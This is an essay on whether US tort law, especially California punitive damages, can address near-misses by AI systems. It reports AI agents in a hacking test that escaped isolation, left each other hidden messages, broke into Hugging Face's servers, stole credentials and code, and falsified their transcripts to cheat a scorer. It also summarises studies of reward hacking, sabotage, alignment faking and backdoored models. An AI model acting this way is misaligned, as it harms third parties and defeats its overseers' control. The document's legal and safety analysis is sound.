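A language model's flattery, cheating and lying all come from a single set of numbers that the developer adjusts during training, so a shared cause is more plausible for them than for a wet floor and an overfilled tower, which have little in common physically. Researchers can look for a shared cause by training a model to do one bad thing and then checking what else it does.

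In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. The trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to eight selected questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to those questions. Some of the trained model's answers included the claim that AI should enslave humans. On a broader set of questions, its rate of harmful or hostile answers was about 6%.

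The researchers then changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code to use in a security class. The model learned to write the same bad code, but the broader misbehaviour essentially disappeared. Something like a willingness to harm the user seems to have spread, rather than the habit of writing bad code. The broader misbehaviour was weaker in an open model from Alibaba. In the version *Nature* published in January 2026, it was stronger in OpenAI's newer GPT-4.1, which gave misaligned answers in up to half of cases.

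In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI later identified a possible mechanism. Certain patterns of activity inside the model grew stronger after this kind of training, including one they called a "toxic persona". Retraining the model on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored its good behaviour. If one internal pattern can drive many kinds of misbehaviour, a single precaution might reduce all of them.

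Nobody trains a commercial model to write insecure code on purpose, so an Anthropic study from November 2025 is closer to real conditions. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, examines reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing the task, for example by making a test program quit before it can report a failure. The researchers gave a model information about such tricks, then trained it on real Anthropic coding tasks that they knew it could cheat on.

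The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with imaginary criminals. When researchers asked it to work on software for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. It reasoned about pretending to have good values in about half of its answers to a simple question about its goals.

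Two of the study's other results make the question harder for a court. After the researchers tried to correct the model with ordinary safety training, based on conversations like those users have with a chatbot, it behaved well in conversation but continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent. For that precaution, the elasticity of the agent's dangerous behaviour with respect to chat harms was close to zero, although both had come from the same source. Like BP, a developer could have improved the figure it watched without making the dangerous part safer.

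But when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, its broader misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, even though it still cheated in more than 99% of cases. So two models could cheat equally often and present very different risks. If a customer sued over software that a model had faked, the plaintiff's experts could not tell from the cheating alone how close the case was to a catastrophe. They would also need to know how the developer had trained the model.

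Training a model to cheat in harmless ways can also lead to worse behaviour. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on about a thousand examples of gaming small tasks, such as writing a poem to please a flawed grader. The model then wrote fantasies about dictatorship and tried to avoid shutdown. Smaller models also learned to cheat but showed less of this other behaviour.

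The evidence on flattery is thinner. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks it could game, from agreeing with users' political opinions to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then let it rewrite the program that computed its own reward, which it had not done in training. It did so in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about 0.14%, and tried to hide the change in seven of those. A comparison model without this training never did so in 100,000 attempts. Training the flattery away made the tampering rarer but did not eliminate it.

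Flattery, cheating and deception can therefore have a common source, but the strength of the link varies with the behaviour and the training. It appears strong between cheating and deception in the Anthropic experiment and very weak between flattery and tampering. In all of these experiments, researchers set out to produce the bad behaviour. The experiments show that a developer could make a model in which a small failure and a dangerous one come from the same flaw, but not how often released models are like that.

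The effect of a precaution is easier to test in AI than in mines or refineries. A developer can retrain a copy of a model with an extra precaution and compare the two, which nobody can do with a refinery. That experiment would come close to measuring the elasticity directly. It would be expensive for a large model, and the developer would hold everything needed to run it, so a plaintiff would need a judge to order the company to cooperate.

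### Catastrophes that give no warning

In *The limits of liability* (2024), a short post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that his plan for punitive damages in near-miss cases would not reduce uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce "warning shots". He does not list these risks, but the evidence above suggests several.

A model may behave well until a particular condition arises. Betley and colleagues showed this on a small scale by training a model to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. The model gave hostile answers when the phrase was present and seemed normal otherwise, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have found nothing. A capable system that waited until it could succeed would also seem normal until it acted. Ordinary users would have no injuries to report, and the first failure might be the catastrophe. Weil is counting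 on a similar system acting before it can succeed, and so failing first.

If thousands of companies run the same model, a rare event such as a war or a sudden change in the financial markets could also expose a shared flaw and make all the copies fail on the same day. With older technology, one machine usually breaks before the others, and its owner can sue.

Biological weapons pose a different difficulty, because a failed attempt to make a pathogen with a model's help will probably hurt nobody, and the police may never hear of it. A successful attempt may start a pandemic. Intermediate cases, such as an accidental infection in a makeshift laboratory, could occur but may be few compared with the number of attempts. By contrast, an agent that breaks into a company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026, leaves a victim with a reason to sue and often a record of what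 happened.

Other dangers may produce many early signs but no lawsuit. Weil gives the example of AI systems that spread misinformation or interfere in elections, where no single plaintiff can trace a particular loss to a particular defendant. A gradual loss of human control over important institutions would raise the same problem, because each step would be too small or diffuse for a court to deal with. Weil also notes that governments can often refuse to be sued, and that officials respond more to political pressure than to costs. If a government took over the leading AI companies, their systems might have near misses every month without anyone being able to collect damages.

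## What a plaintiff must prove before punitive damages are possible

Convincing a jury that an AI system came close to causing a catastrophe does not by itself entitle a plaintiff to punitive damages. The court must first decide whether the law compensates this kind of loss, which legal claim fits, whether the defendant's fault caused the injury, and what the company's senior people knew.

### An injury the law compensates

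Negligence law protects people against physical injury and property damage much better than against purely financial loss. If a delivery robot breaks a cyclist's leg, the cyclist can recover medical bills and lost wages. But under the economic loss rule, people who lose only money usually recover nothing in negligence unless they had a contract or some other special relationship with the defendant. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender lost money after relying on a careless audit report, and New York's highest court would not let it recover for the accountants' negligence.

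Ramakrishnan applies the rule to an AI agent that defrauds a stranger to keep its user's online business profitable. Even a careless developer would owe the stranger nothing in negligence. He compares the developer to a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and chatters about the market to someone who then buys the wrong shares. He thinks most people would see the two cases as very different, but established doctrine treats them alike. Courts also recognise emotional harm in negligence only in narrow circumstances, so a child who suffers severe distress after a chatbot engages in sexual conversation may have no negligence claim.

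The rule excludes some of the cases that Weil most needs. In his example of a power-seeking system that fails early, the system scams people online to build up resources, and its victims would have lost only money. Someone poisoned by a chatbot's wrong dosage advice would easily pass the test, although that injury is much less closely tied to catastrophic risk. The patients in his clinical trial example would also pass, but only because the drug made them physically ill, since deception alone would not have been enough.

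Ramakrishnan wants courts to close the gap by requiring developers to take care not to release agents that do things, such as fraud, that a human could do only by committing a crime or an intentional tort. He finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for failing to supervise the employee responsible, who the bank knew or should have known might commit fraud. He argues that a developer has an even closer connection to its agent because it made the agent.

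Customers face another obstacle because they have usually accepted the developer's terms, and software companies' terms commonly cap what the company owes and send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a jury. California does not let a company use a contract to escape responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury, so a cap should not block punitive damages for malice. Arbitration clauses are harder to avoid, and an arbitrator's decision sets no precedent and often stays private.

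If a firm's AI coding agent deleted the firm's customer database, the firm would probably have to arbitrate against the developer. If the agent instead broke into a stranger's database, the stranger could go to court because they would have signed nothing. Weil's proposal is mainly about such third parties because, as he told AXRP, the price of a product does not reflect the risk to them.

### A claim that fits the facts

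According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Proving carelessness usually requires technical experts, and many of the best-qualified have worked for the leading AI companies, own shares in them, or depend on them for access to their models.

Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction" doctrine. If a model did something plainly unacceptable, such as stealing or encouraging a user's suicide, the jury could infer carelessness from that behaviour alone. This would make compensation easier to win, but a jury would need much more to find malice.

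Under product liability law, a plaintiff harmed by a defective product sometimes does not have to prove fault. However, no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product. The doctrine also covers only what a company sells or distributes, so it would not apply to a model that escapes from an internal test, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face. When a company has released its model to the public, plaintiffs tend to plead both negligence and product liability. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, a plaintiff suing as Doe claimed negligence, design defect and failure to warn, and asked for punitive damages.

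The obvious claim after a break-in is interference with property, which in California requires actual damage. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former Intel employee sent thousands of the company's workers emails criticising Intel. The California Supreme Court held that Intel had no claim, because the emails had not damaged its computers or impaired how they worked. Ramakrishnan concludes that a company has no tort remedy when an AI model repeatedly enters its database without harming it, even if the company spends a great deal investigating.

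California's computer-crime statute, section 502 of the Penal Code, lets the owner or lessee of a computer system or data sue over unauthorised access that caused damage or loss. The loss can include the reasonable cost of checking whether anything was altered, so a firm that spent $400,000 making sure an AI agent had left its files alone could claim that amount. The court may also order the defendant to pay the firm's legal fees. The firm must sue within three years of the act or of discovering the damage, whichever is later.

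For punitive damages under section 502, the violation must also be wilful, and the plaintiff must prove oppression, fraud or malice by clear and convincing evidence. Even then, the court can decline to award them. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue only for compensation and court orders, so the California statute is more promising for Weil's purposes.

### Causation and the defence that the AI acted alone

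A plaintiff must show that the developer's carelessness caused the injury, not just that the developer was careless and its model did the harm. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice and its developer had skipped a round of safety testing. The patient has to show that the missing tests would have led the developer to, for example, delay the release or add a safeguard. Weil thinks this requirement will defeat many negligence claims, since nobody can trace the chain of causes inside a model.

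Ramakrishnan is less worried, because courts have often relaxed the requirement when it would shut out a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. When a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, for example, the victim can rarely prove that they would have obeyed the warning, so some courts let the jury presume that they would have.

He sees more difficulty when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that anyone can run a copy. A company that runs the model on its own servers can keep logs, but a hacker who uses a copy may leave no trace of which model it was. Publishing the weights can therefore be safer for the developer in court, even though it is the riskier form of release, but a jury might also find that choice careless.

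A developer might also argue that it did not cause the harm because its agent made its own decision. California has barred that defence since 1 January 2026. Under AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

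AB 316 bars a developer from defending itself by blaming the AI's independence. The developer can still argue that it took reasonable care, or that its customer caused the harm by removing the safeguards. The plaintiff must also still prove each part of the claim, which matters most under section 502 because it covers only people who act "knowingly". If an agent enters a hospital's network while its developer's staff are asleep, the hospital must still show that the developer knowingly accessed the network or caused the access, and AB 316 does not attribute the agent's knowledge to the company.

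### Malice, and whose malice counts

A plaintiff who has proved all of this is entitled to compensation. To get punitive damages in California, the plaintiff must also prove oppression, fraud or malice under section 3294 of the Civil Code. The evidence must be clear and convincing, a stricter standard than the usual one of more likely than not.

Malice is the most likely of the three to apply in an AI case. It means that the defendant either intended to injure the plaintiff or engaged in "despicable conduct" with "a willful and conscious disregard" of other people's rights or safety. In *College Hospital v. Superior Court* (1994), quoted in the notes to Justia's *CACI No. 3946. Punitive Damages* (a standard jury instruction), the California Supreme Court held that conscious disregard is not enough without despicable conduct, and it connected "despicable" with "base", "vile" and "contemptible".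 California therefore requires more than the recklessness that Weil describes as the usual minimum.

Suppose a safety team misreads an alarming test result, and the company releases a model that goes on to delete a hospital's records. That is an honest mistake, though it may be negligent. If the chief executive had read the result correctly and released the model anyway to beat a rival, a jury could find malice. Punitive damages require evidence that points clearly to malice. The appellate law firm Horvitz & Levy cites published cases that allow them only if the evidence is inconsistent with mere negligence or honest mistake. Courts do not apply this rule uniformly, and the firm has criticised a decision that let a jury infer malice from ambiguous facts.

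When the defendant is a corporation, the malice must belong to an officer, director or managing agent. The California Supreme Court defined managing agents in *White v. Ultramar* (1999) as employees with enough independent authority that their decisions ultimately determine corporate policy. An engineer who ignores a warning would rarely qualify, though the head of a safety division might. According to Horvitz & Levy's *Court of Appeal vacates punitive damages* (2018), the state supreme court has set "a fairly high bar".

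An AI system's own misconduct does not meet this test, because the system is not an officer, a director or a managing agent. This is true even of the system in Weil's clinical trial, although a person who behaved the same way would probably be guilty of both fraud and oppression. Even a human subordinate's malice would not be enough. In another case that Horvitz & Levy describe, a managing agent approved an employee's dismissal on the recommendation of lower-level staff. An appeals court struck out the punitive damages because nothing showed that he knew of any malice on their part. An executive who launches a model without knowing that it deceives people is in much the same position.

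A plaintiff can meet the test with evidence of what managers knew. Section 3294 makes an employer liable for punitive damages if a manager knew in advance that an employee was unfit and employed that person with conscious disregard for others, or if a manager authorised or ratified the wrong. The legislature wrote these rules for human employees, so a court would have to decide whether they extend to software. But the facts would often fit. A vice-president might see a model attack outside computers in a trial run and connect it to the internet anyway. Or a director might learn that an agent has been copying strangers' data and let it continue because the results are good. Either decision could also count as the manager's own malice, in which case the court would not need to treat the model as an employee.

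In the state's suit over the Hugging Face attack, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. A private plaintiff seeking punitive damages would have to prove that someone senior ignored the signs, because an officer who missed them was at most careless, and carelessness is not enough. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, the family's allegation does concern someone senior enough, since it claims that the chief executive personally overruled safety staff.

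A company suing under section 502 may be able to avoid the managing-agent rule. Section 502 borrows section 3294's definitions of oppression, fraud and malice but does not mention the rule, and the rule, as written, limits only damages awarded under section 3294. A hacked company could therefore argue that it need not trace the malice to a senior manager. A judge might reply that a corporation can be malicious only through people, and that the legislature probably did not want a lower standard for hacking than for poisoning.

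### Plaintiffs who cannot collect, and limits on the rest

Section 3294 allows punitive damages only "in addition to the actual damages", so a plaintiff who claims no actual damages cannot receive punitive damages. This excludes the California Attorney General's suit against OpenAI, whose *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* seeks court orders and penalties. The suit relies on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law. California courts do not award damages under the Unfair Competition Law, and its civil penalties are at most $2,500 per violation. Penalties for many violations could still add up to a large total, but that total would not be scaled to the size of a catastrophe.

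Whether a government can seek punitive damages depends on the type of claim it brings. The city of Modesto, California, sued Dow and other companies over pollution that had harmed the city itself, and a jury awarded $75 million in punitive damages. An appeals court vacated the punitive damages in 2018. If an AI agent wrecked a city's water-billing system, the city could likewise sue for its own losses.

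Advocacy groups that want only a court order cannot collect punitive damages either. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in September 2026. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group seeks no damages, only an order barring OpenAI and its agents from unauthorised access to computers. The group could not have sued for damages under section 502 because it does not own the computers that the agents attacked. It sued under the Unfair Competition Law instead, on the ground that it had to divert staff and money to deal with the attack. Only Hugging Face, or another owner or lessee who suffered a loss, could claim punitive damages under section 502 for the same events.

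In death cases, whether punitive damages are possible depends on who sues. Relatives who sue for their own loss bring a wrongful-death claim, for which California allows punitive damages only if the defendant has been convicted of a felony for the killing. Companies are rarely convicted of such felonies, but the utility PG&E pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire. The dead person's estate can bring a separate claim and recover the punitive damages that the person could have recovered had they survived.

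But the estate inherits only a claim for harm the person suffered before death. Suppose an AI system running a chemical plant releases chlorine, and one worker dies instantly while another dies after two days in hospital. The second worker's estate can seek punitive damages for those two days, but the first worker's estate may have nothing to claim. Even the second estate's compensation may be small, because the family's own loss falls under a separate claim. A small compensatory award reduces any punitive award that must be proportionate to it.

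The US Constitution's due process clause requires punitive damages to be in proportion to compensation. It also allows a jury to punish a defendant only for the conduct that harmed the plaintiff, not for harm to people outside the case. The US Supreme Court has indicated that courts will rarely uphold punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation. In Weil's clinical trial, each patient would receive 200 times as much in punitive damages as in compensation.

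### Releasing a model that nobody can make safe

Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether a developer that took every available precaution can be negligent. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that a negligence plaintiff must identify a precaution the developer failed to take, so someone injured by model behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent would lose. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be negligent. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

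Ramakrishnan also argues that a developer "would invite a punitive damages award" if it defended itself by claiming that it could not reduce the risk of egregiously dangerous behaviour. The company would have to admit that it knew the model might behave dangerously, had no means of preventing this, and released it anyway. He found no AI developer that had tried this defence. All of them instead claimed to have taken reasonable precautions, and OpenAI's answer in *Raine* stressed its thorough testing.

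This is probably the best route under existing law to punitive damages for the kind of near miss that interests Weil. It works best against a developer that knew of a large risk. Ramakrishnan takes the legal standard from a general summary of American tort law, which requires "reckless indifference" to others' rights. California law requires more. A developer that published its test results, released the model in stages and believed the remaining danger was small would not look despicable to many jurors.

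The probability of harm matters too. In *Taylor v. Superior Court* (1979), a drunk-driving case, the California Supreme Court held that conscious disregard means being aware of the "probable" dangerous consequences of one's conduct and deliberately failing to avoid them. A 0.2% chance of catastrophe, as in Weil's clinical trial, is not probable in the ordinary sense, however bad the catastrophe would be. But a company with a billion users can be almost certain that its chatbot will hurt some of them. Under this test, a court could more easily punish the company for those frequent injuries than for a one-in-500 chance of killing a million people. The malice requirement may therefore steer punitive damages towards common harms and away from rare, enormous ones, which is nearly the opposite of what Weil intends.

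### The cost of knowing about a risk

If punitive damages depend on what managers knew, a company has a reason to keep them from knowing. Ramakrishnan considers this one of the worst side effects of tort liability. A developer that investigates a danger can use its investigation to show reasonable care. But the investigation also creates records, which a developer that never ran the test would not have, and those records may help a plaintiff prove that the model could cause the injury and that the company knew it. Proof of that knowledge makes punitive damages possible.

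Makers of drugs, chemicals and cars face a similar temptation, but regulators can order them to test their products and report defects. Ramakrishnan thinks the effect is more dangerous in AI, because it has no comparable regulator and society depends heavily on developers to discover the risks. He argues that strict liability would not solve the problem, since evidence of blame would still expose developers to punitive damages. Abolishing punitive damages would remove that exposure, but he opposes it because compensation alone can give companies too little reason to take care.

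California's managing-agent rule also gives companies an incentive to let their engineers test freely but keep the worst results out of reports to executives. If a plaintiff could prove that a company had deliberately adopted such a policy, a jury might treat the policy itself as conscious disregard. An executive who has signed a risk assessment required by the state's frontier AI law can hardly deny knowing about the risks it describes. But a company that assessed a risk, disclosed it and followed its published plan has good evidence that its conduct was not despicable.

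### Weil's case against the recklessness requirement

Weil would remove the requirement altogether. Knowledge and motive matter when the aim is to punish people who behaved very badly, but his version of punitive damages would charge a developer for a risk, which exists whether or not anybody was reckless. In his example, a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. If its developer reached that estimate honestly and carefully, few jurors would call the release reckless, so with the requirement in place the developer would pay nothing for $80 billion of expected harm.

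He told AXRP that a developer facing such odds should be willing to wait six months for better tools for understanding its model, and should be as careful as if it owned the world and could lose the world's entire value. A rule that punishes only recklessness gives the developer no reason to be that careful.

Dropping the requirement would also reduce a company's incentive to avoid learning about dangers, since the company could owe punitive damages without proof that its executives knew of the danger. Some incentive would remain, because an alarming test result could still raise the jury's estimate of the risk, and therefore the award.

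Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability applies even more strongly here. A developer captures only part of the good that its model does, so if it must pay for every injury, it may withdraw a medical chatbot that saves more people than it harms. Punitive damages against a blameless developer would make that more likely. Weil's answer is to subsidise beneficial uses directly, with grants, tax credits or prizes. Ramakrishnan replies that general subsidies would not help much, because the developer would still have a reason to restrict each capability that might lead to a lawsuit. Only finely targeted payments would offset that, and he does not expect a legislature to create them soon.

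## AI agents that break into or damage computer systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it. This is the closest real event to the near miss that Weil imagines, and Hugging Face could sue over it. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued OpenAI for damages over the break-in.

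### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public, and the other was a research model of similar size that it did not plan to release. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw, and the agent must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its public models from hacking so that it could see the most the models could do. It intended the agents to work alone on isolated virtual computers without internet access. KQED pointed out that their instructions covered hacking the test software but not another company's servers.

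The agents got around both restrictions, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They left notes for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software, and used the same service to reach the internet. The first note dates from 12 May, during training. By early July the agents were using the service so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the routes it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day the agents had found new routes and rebuilt their message board.

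On 10 July an agent found login credentials that users of Hugging Face had left exposed online. The next day, agents used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands on its servers. OpenAI counts 41 affected servers in its technical report and says the agents gained full control of at least one. The agents copied four private code repositories and some internal data, and collected passwords for other systems, including the company's messaging platform. State attorneys general cite Hugging Face's count of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026).

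Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the intrusion three days later without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI did not notice until 19 July, when agents set off an alarm by attacking its own systems. It connected the two incidents the following day. By then, agents running on a different research model had taken administrator control of a group of OpenAI's research computers.

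### What the agents were after

OpenAI let three outside investigators examine the agents' records. Two were from METR and the third, Ryan Greenblatt, was from Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack.

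Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw ExploitGym assigned them could not yield the code. Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right codes without doing the hacking. But they believed the scoring program would read the record of their work and reject a code obtained by cheating. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this record, so the agents could have submitted the codes days earlier, and the attack gained them nothing.

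Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that they were acting outside their task. One wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized," before deciding that the goal mattered more. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Wijk and colleagues attribute this to the agents' belief that the group's research into cheating would be useful to everyone on the board, and to their general inclination to help other agents.

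A plaintiff would have trouble using these records. OpenAI holds them, and there were more than 70,000 messages and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that they describe as often unreliable. Some of the agents had also learned to falsify their transcripts, showing one command while running another. At least 96 transcripts contain clear examples. All the examples the investigators saw were small tests, but they could not rule out others. At trial, both sides' experts would have to rely on evidence that the defendant's own agents had altered.

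### What Hugging Face could claim

Damages could compensate Hugging Face for the injury itself. No figure for its loss appears to be public, but it had to trace what the agents had done, replace its credentials and repair its systems. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* (2026) reports that commercial AI tools refused to analyse the attackers' code because they could not distinguish a victim from a hacker, so the company used an open Chinese model instead. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing power for its own investigation. Hugging Face's costs may have been of the same order of magnitude, so this section uses $5 million as an illustration.

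It is less clear which claim Hugging Face could bring. The economic loss rule is an obstacle to a negligence suit, which leaves section 502, California's computer-crime statute. Section 502 covers only defendants who act knowingly, and OpenAI did not know about the intrusion until a week after it ended. Hugging Face would have to argue that OpenAI acted through its agents, or that it knowingly ran a test that would lead to break-ins.

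OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face and asked it on 17 July whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's own data. Hugging Face might therefore also sue for breach of its terms of service, although a contract claim would not support punitive damages.

Other victims had smaller losses. The agents took over an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud-computing company, and used it to attack Hugging Face. They also downloaded a private file from a Hugging Face user's account. These victims could sue, but few would spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on a lawsuit to recover the cost of resetting passwords.

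### How closely the attack was tied to a catastrophe

The attack meets some of Hanson's eight danger signs clearly and others only on a generous reading.

| Hanson's condition | What happened | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Improving itself | The agents built better tools but did not change the models they ran on | No |
| Acting as an agent | They worked for days without human direction | Yes |
| Wide scope of tasks | The models were general-purpose, but the test was narrow | Arguable |
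| Deceiving people intentionally | They falsified records to fool a scoring program, not a person | Arguable |
| Negligent monitoring by owners | Earlier warnings did not lead OpenAI to end the tests | Probably |
| Values changed greatly | Some agents dropped their own tasks and took up the group's goals | Arguable |
| Fighting owners for control of itself | They escaped their isolation, but in order to cheat on a test | Arguable |
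| Stealing others' property | They took credentials, code and data | Yes |

With M at $1 million and F at 3, as in the clinical trial example, and a loss of $5 million, OpenAI would owe $162 million if three conditions were met. If a jury also accepted the four arguable conditions, OpenAI would owe $13.1 billion. The award would depend mostly on what "deceive", "values" and "control" mean for a program that cheats on tests, and the formula doesn't define these words.

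The case is simpler under the test based on California's frontier AI law, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. These are two of the three kinds of conduct in the statute's definition of catastrophic risk.

To apply Weil's formula, a court would need the elasticity, meaning how much the precautions against the actual harm would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. Here the facts favour a plaintiff. Some security researchers blamed the attack on human error, because OpenAI had failed to seal the test environment. If so, the easiest precaution was to seal it, which might have done little about the larger danger. But OpenAI had already tried a narrow fix, closing the known gaps on 5 and 6 July, and the agents found new ones by 8 July. General precautions were more likely to have worked, such as monitoring the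 agents' reasoning more closely or halting the tests until OpenAI understood what the agents had been doing. These would also have reduced the risk of a worse escape.

OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more common during one of the research model's training runs, and that the training had reinforced it. The company seems to have accidentally produced something like the emergent misalignment that researchers had induced on purpose, though it claims only that the training "may have contributed".

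The size of the risk is much harder to establish than the tie. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", and the California Attorney General quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Both statements would help a plaintiff, but neither gives a probability. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, which a jury would want to know when estimating N.

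The defence would stress that the agents' aim was petty. They were trying to get a better test score, and the attack faded on 12 July, when many of the runs ended and the agents had found nothing useful about the scoring. A plaintiff could apply Weil's point about the clinical trial and answer that OpenAI did not know beforehand that the agents' aims would be so limited. Some of its staff had seen the agents exchanging messages, but OpenAI says it did not yet understand the implications.

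### What OpenAI's managers knew

Some OpenAI staff had seen earlier signs of the problem. In late May an internal team watched an agent use the message board and reach the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents using the internal service to communicate and to probe the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service, and the tests resumed two days later.

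This history gives only limited support for punitive damages in California. The people on call in June were almost certainly not officers, directors or managing agents. OpenAI maintains that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for handling the July incident. If that is true, those leaders were at most careless. OpenAI also patched the service, reported the flaw to its manufacturer and called in outside investigators after the attack. A jury would be unlikely to find that conduct despicable.

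OpenAI's restart of hacking tests on 7 July is the weak point in its position. The company resumed them with the usual filters off, two days after discovering that its agents had seized control of an internal system. A plaintiff would want to know who approved the restart and what that person had read. If the approver was a senior executive who knew about the June alarm, the case for conscious disregard would be much stronger. Outsiders cannot learn this without a court order for documents, and the California Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

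The attorney general also discloses that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which matters more for future cases. The complaint gives examples but no full list, which the state says OpenAI refused to supply. The known targets include the code library RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation, a German wiki and Australian government websites, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses.

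If most of those 80 incidents happened before July and executives knew of them, Hugging Face would have a far better claim to punitive damages. If OpenAI discovered most of them afterwards, when it reviewed its logs, they are evidence of poor monitoring but not of malice. A company that OpenAI's agents break into next year will have a stronger claim either way, since no OpenAI executive could plausibly deny knowing that such attacks happen.

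OpenAI would answer that it has changed its practices. It paused training for two weeks, and its new controls add about 20% to the computing cost of parts of its training. It told reporters that these controls were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but the episode had clearly made them more urgent. So even without a damages suit, OpenAI took the kind of general precautions that Weil's damages are meant to encourage.

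### Who sued, and for what

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, chose not to sue. In late July he asked OpenAI for the complete records of what the agents had done, for researchers to study, and for $100 million worth of computing power to help Hugging Face's users build defences against such attacks. He presented the attack as a problem for the whole field. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July, and no later agreement appears to be public. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* noted that OpenAI did help Hugging Face with the forensic investigation.

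His request was more ambitious than a lawsuit might have been. If Hugging Face had lost $5 million, the constitutional limit would probably have kept punitive damages below $50 million, even if a jury found malice. Delangue has also made malice harder to prove. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that on the day OpenAI admitted responsibility, he said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent". Conscious disregard does not require an intention to harm, but OpenAI's lawyers would certainly read the quotation to a jury.

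Hugging Face's incentives have since changed. In September, Nusca (2026) reported in *Nvidia buys Hugging Face, OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Astra* that Nvidia was buying the company in a $12.9 billion deal. Nvidia, which sells chips to OpenAI, would then decide whether to sue. The deadline for suing under section 502 is July 2029.

Others went to court before any victim did, in these three suits:

| Plaintiff | Filed in 2026 | Defendants | What it asks for |
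|---|---|---|---|
| LASST, a New York non-profit | 29 September | OpenAI | An order against unauthorised access to computers |
| Four advocacy groups | November | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | A court order |
| State of California | 16 November | OpenAI | Court orders, civil penalties and surrender of gains |

None of the suits seeks damages, so none can lead to punitive damages. OpenAI called LASST's suit "completely without merit". It responded to California's suit by complaining that the state had singled it out over a problem every major laboratory shares.

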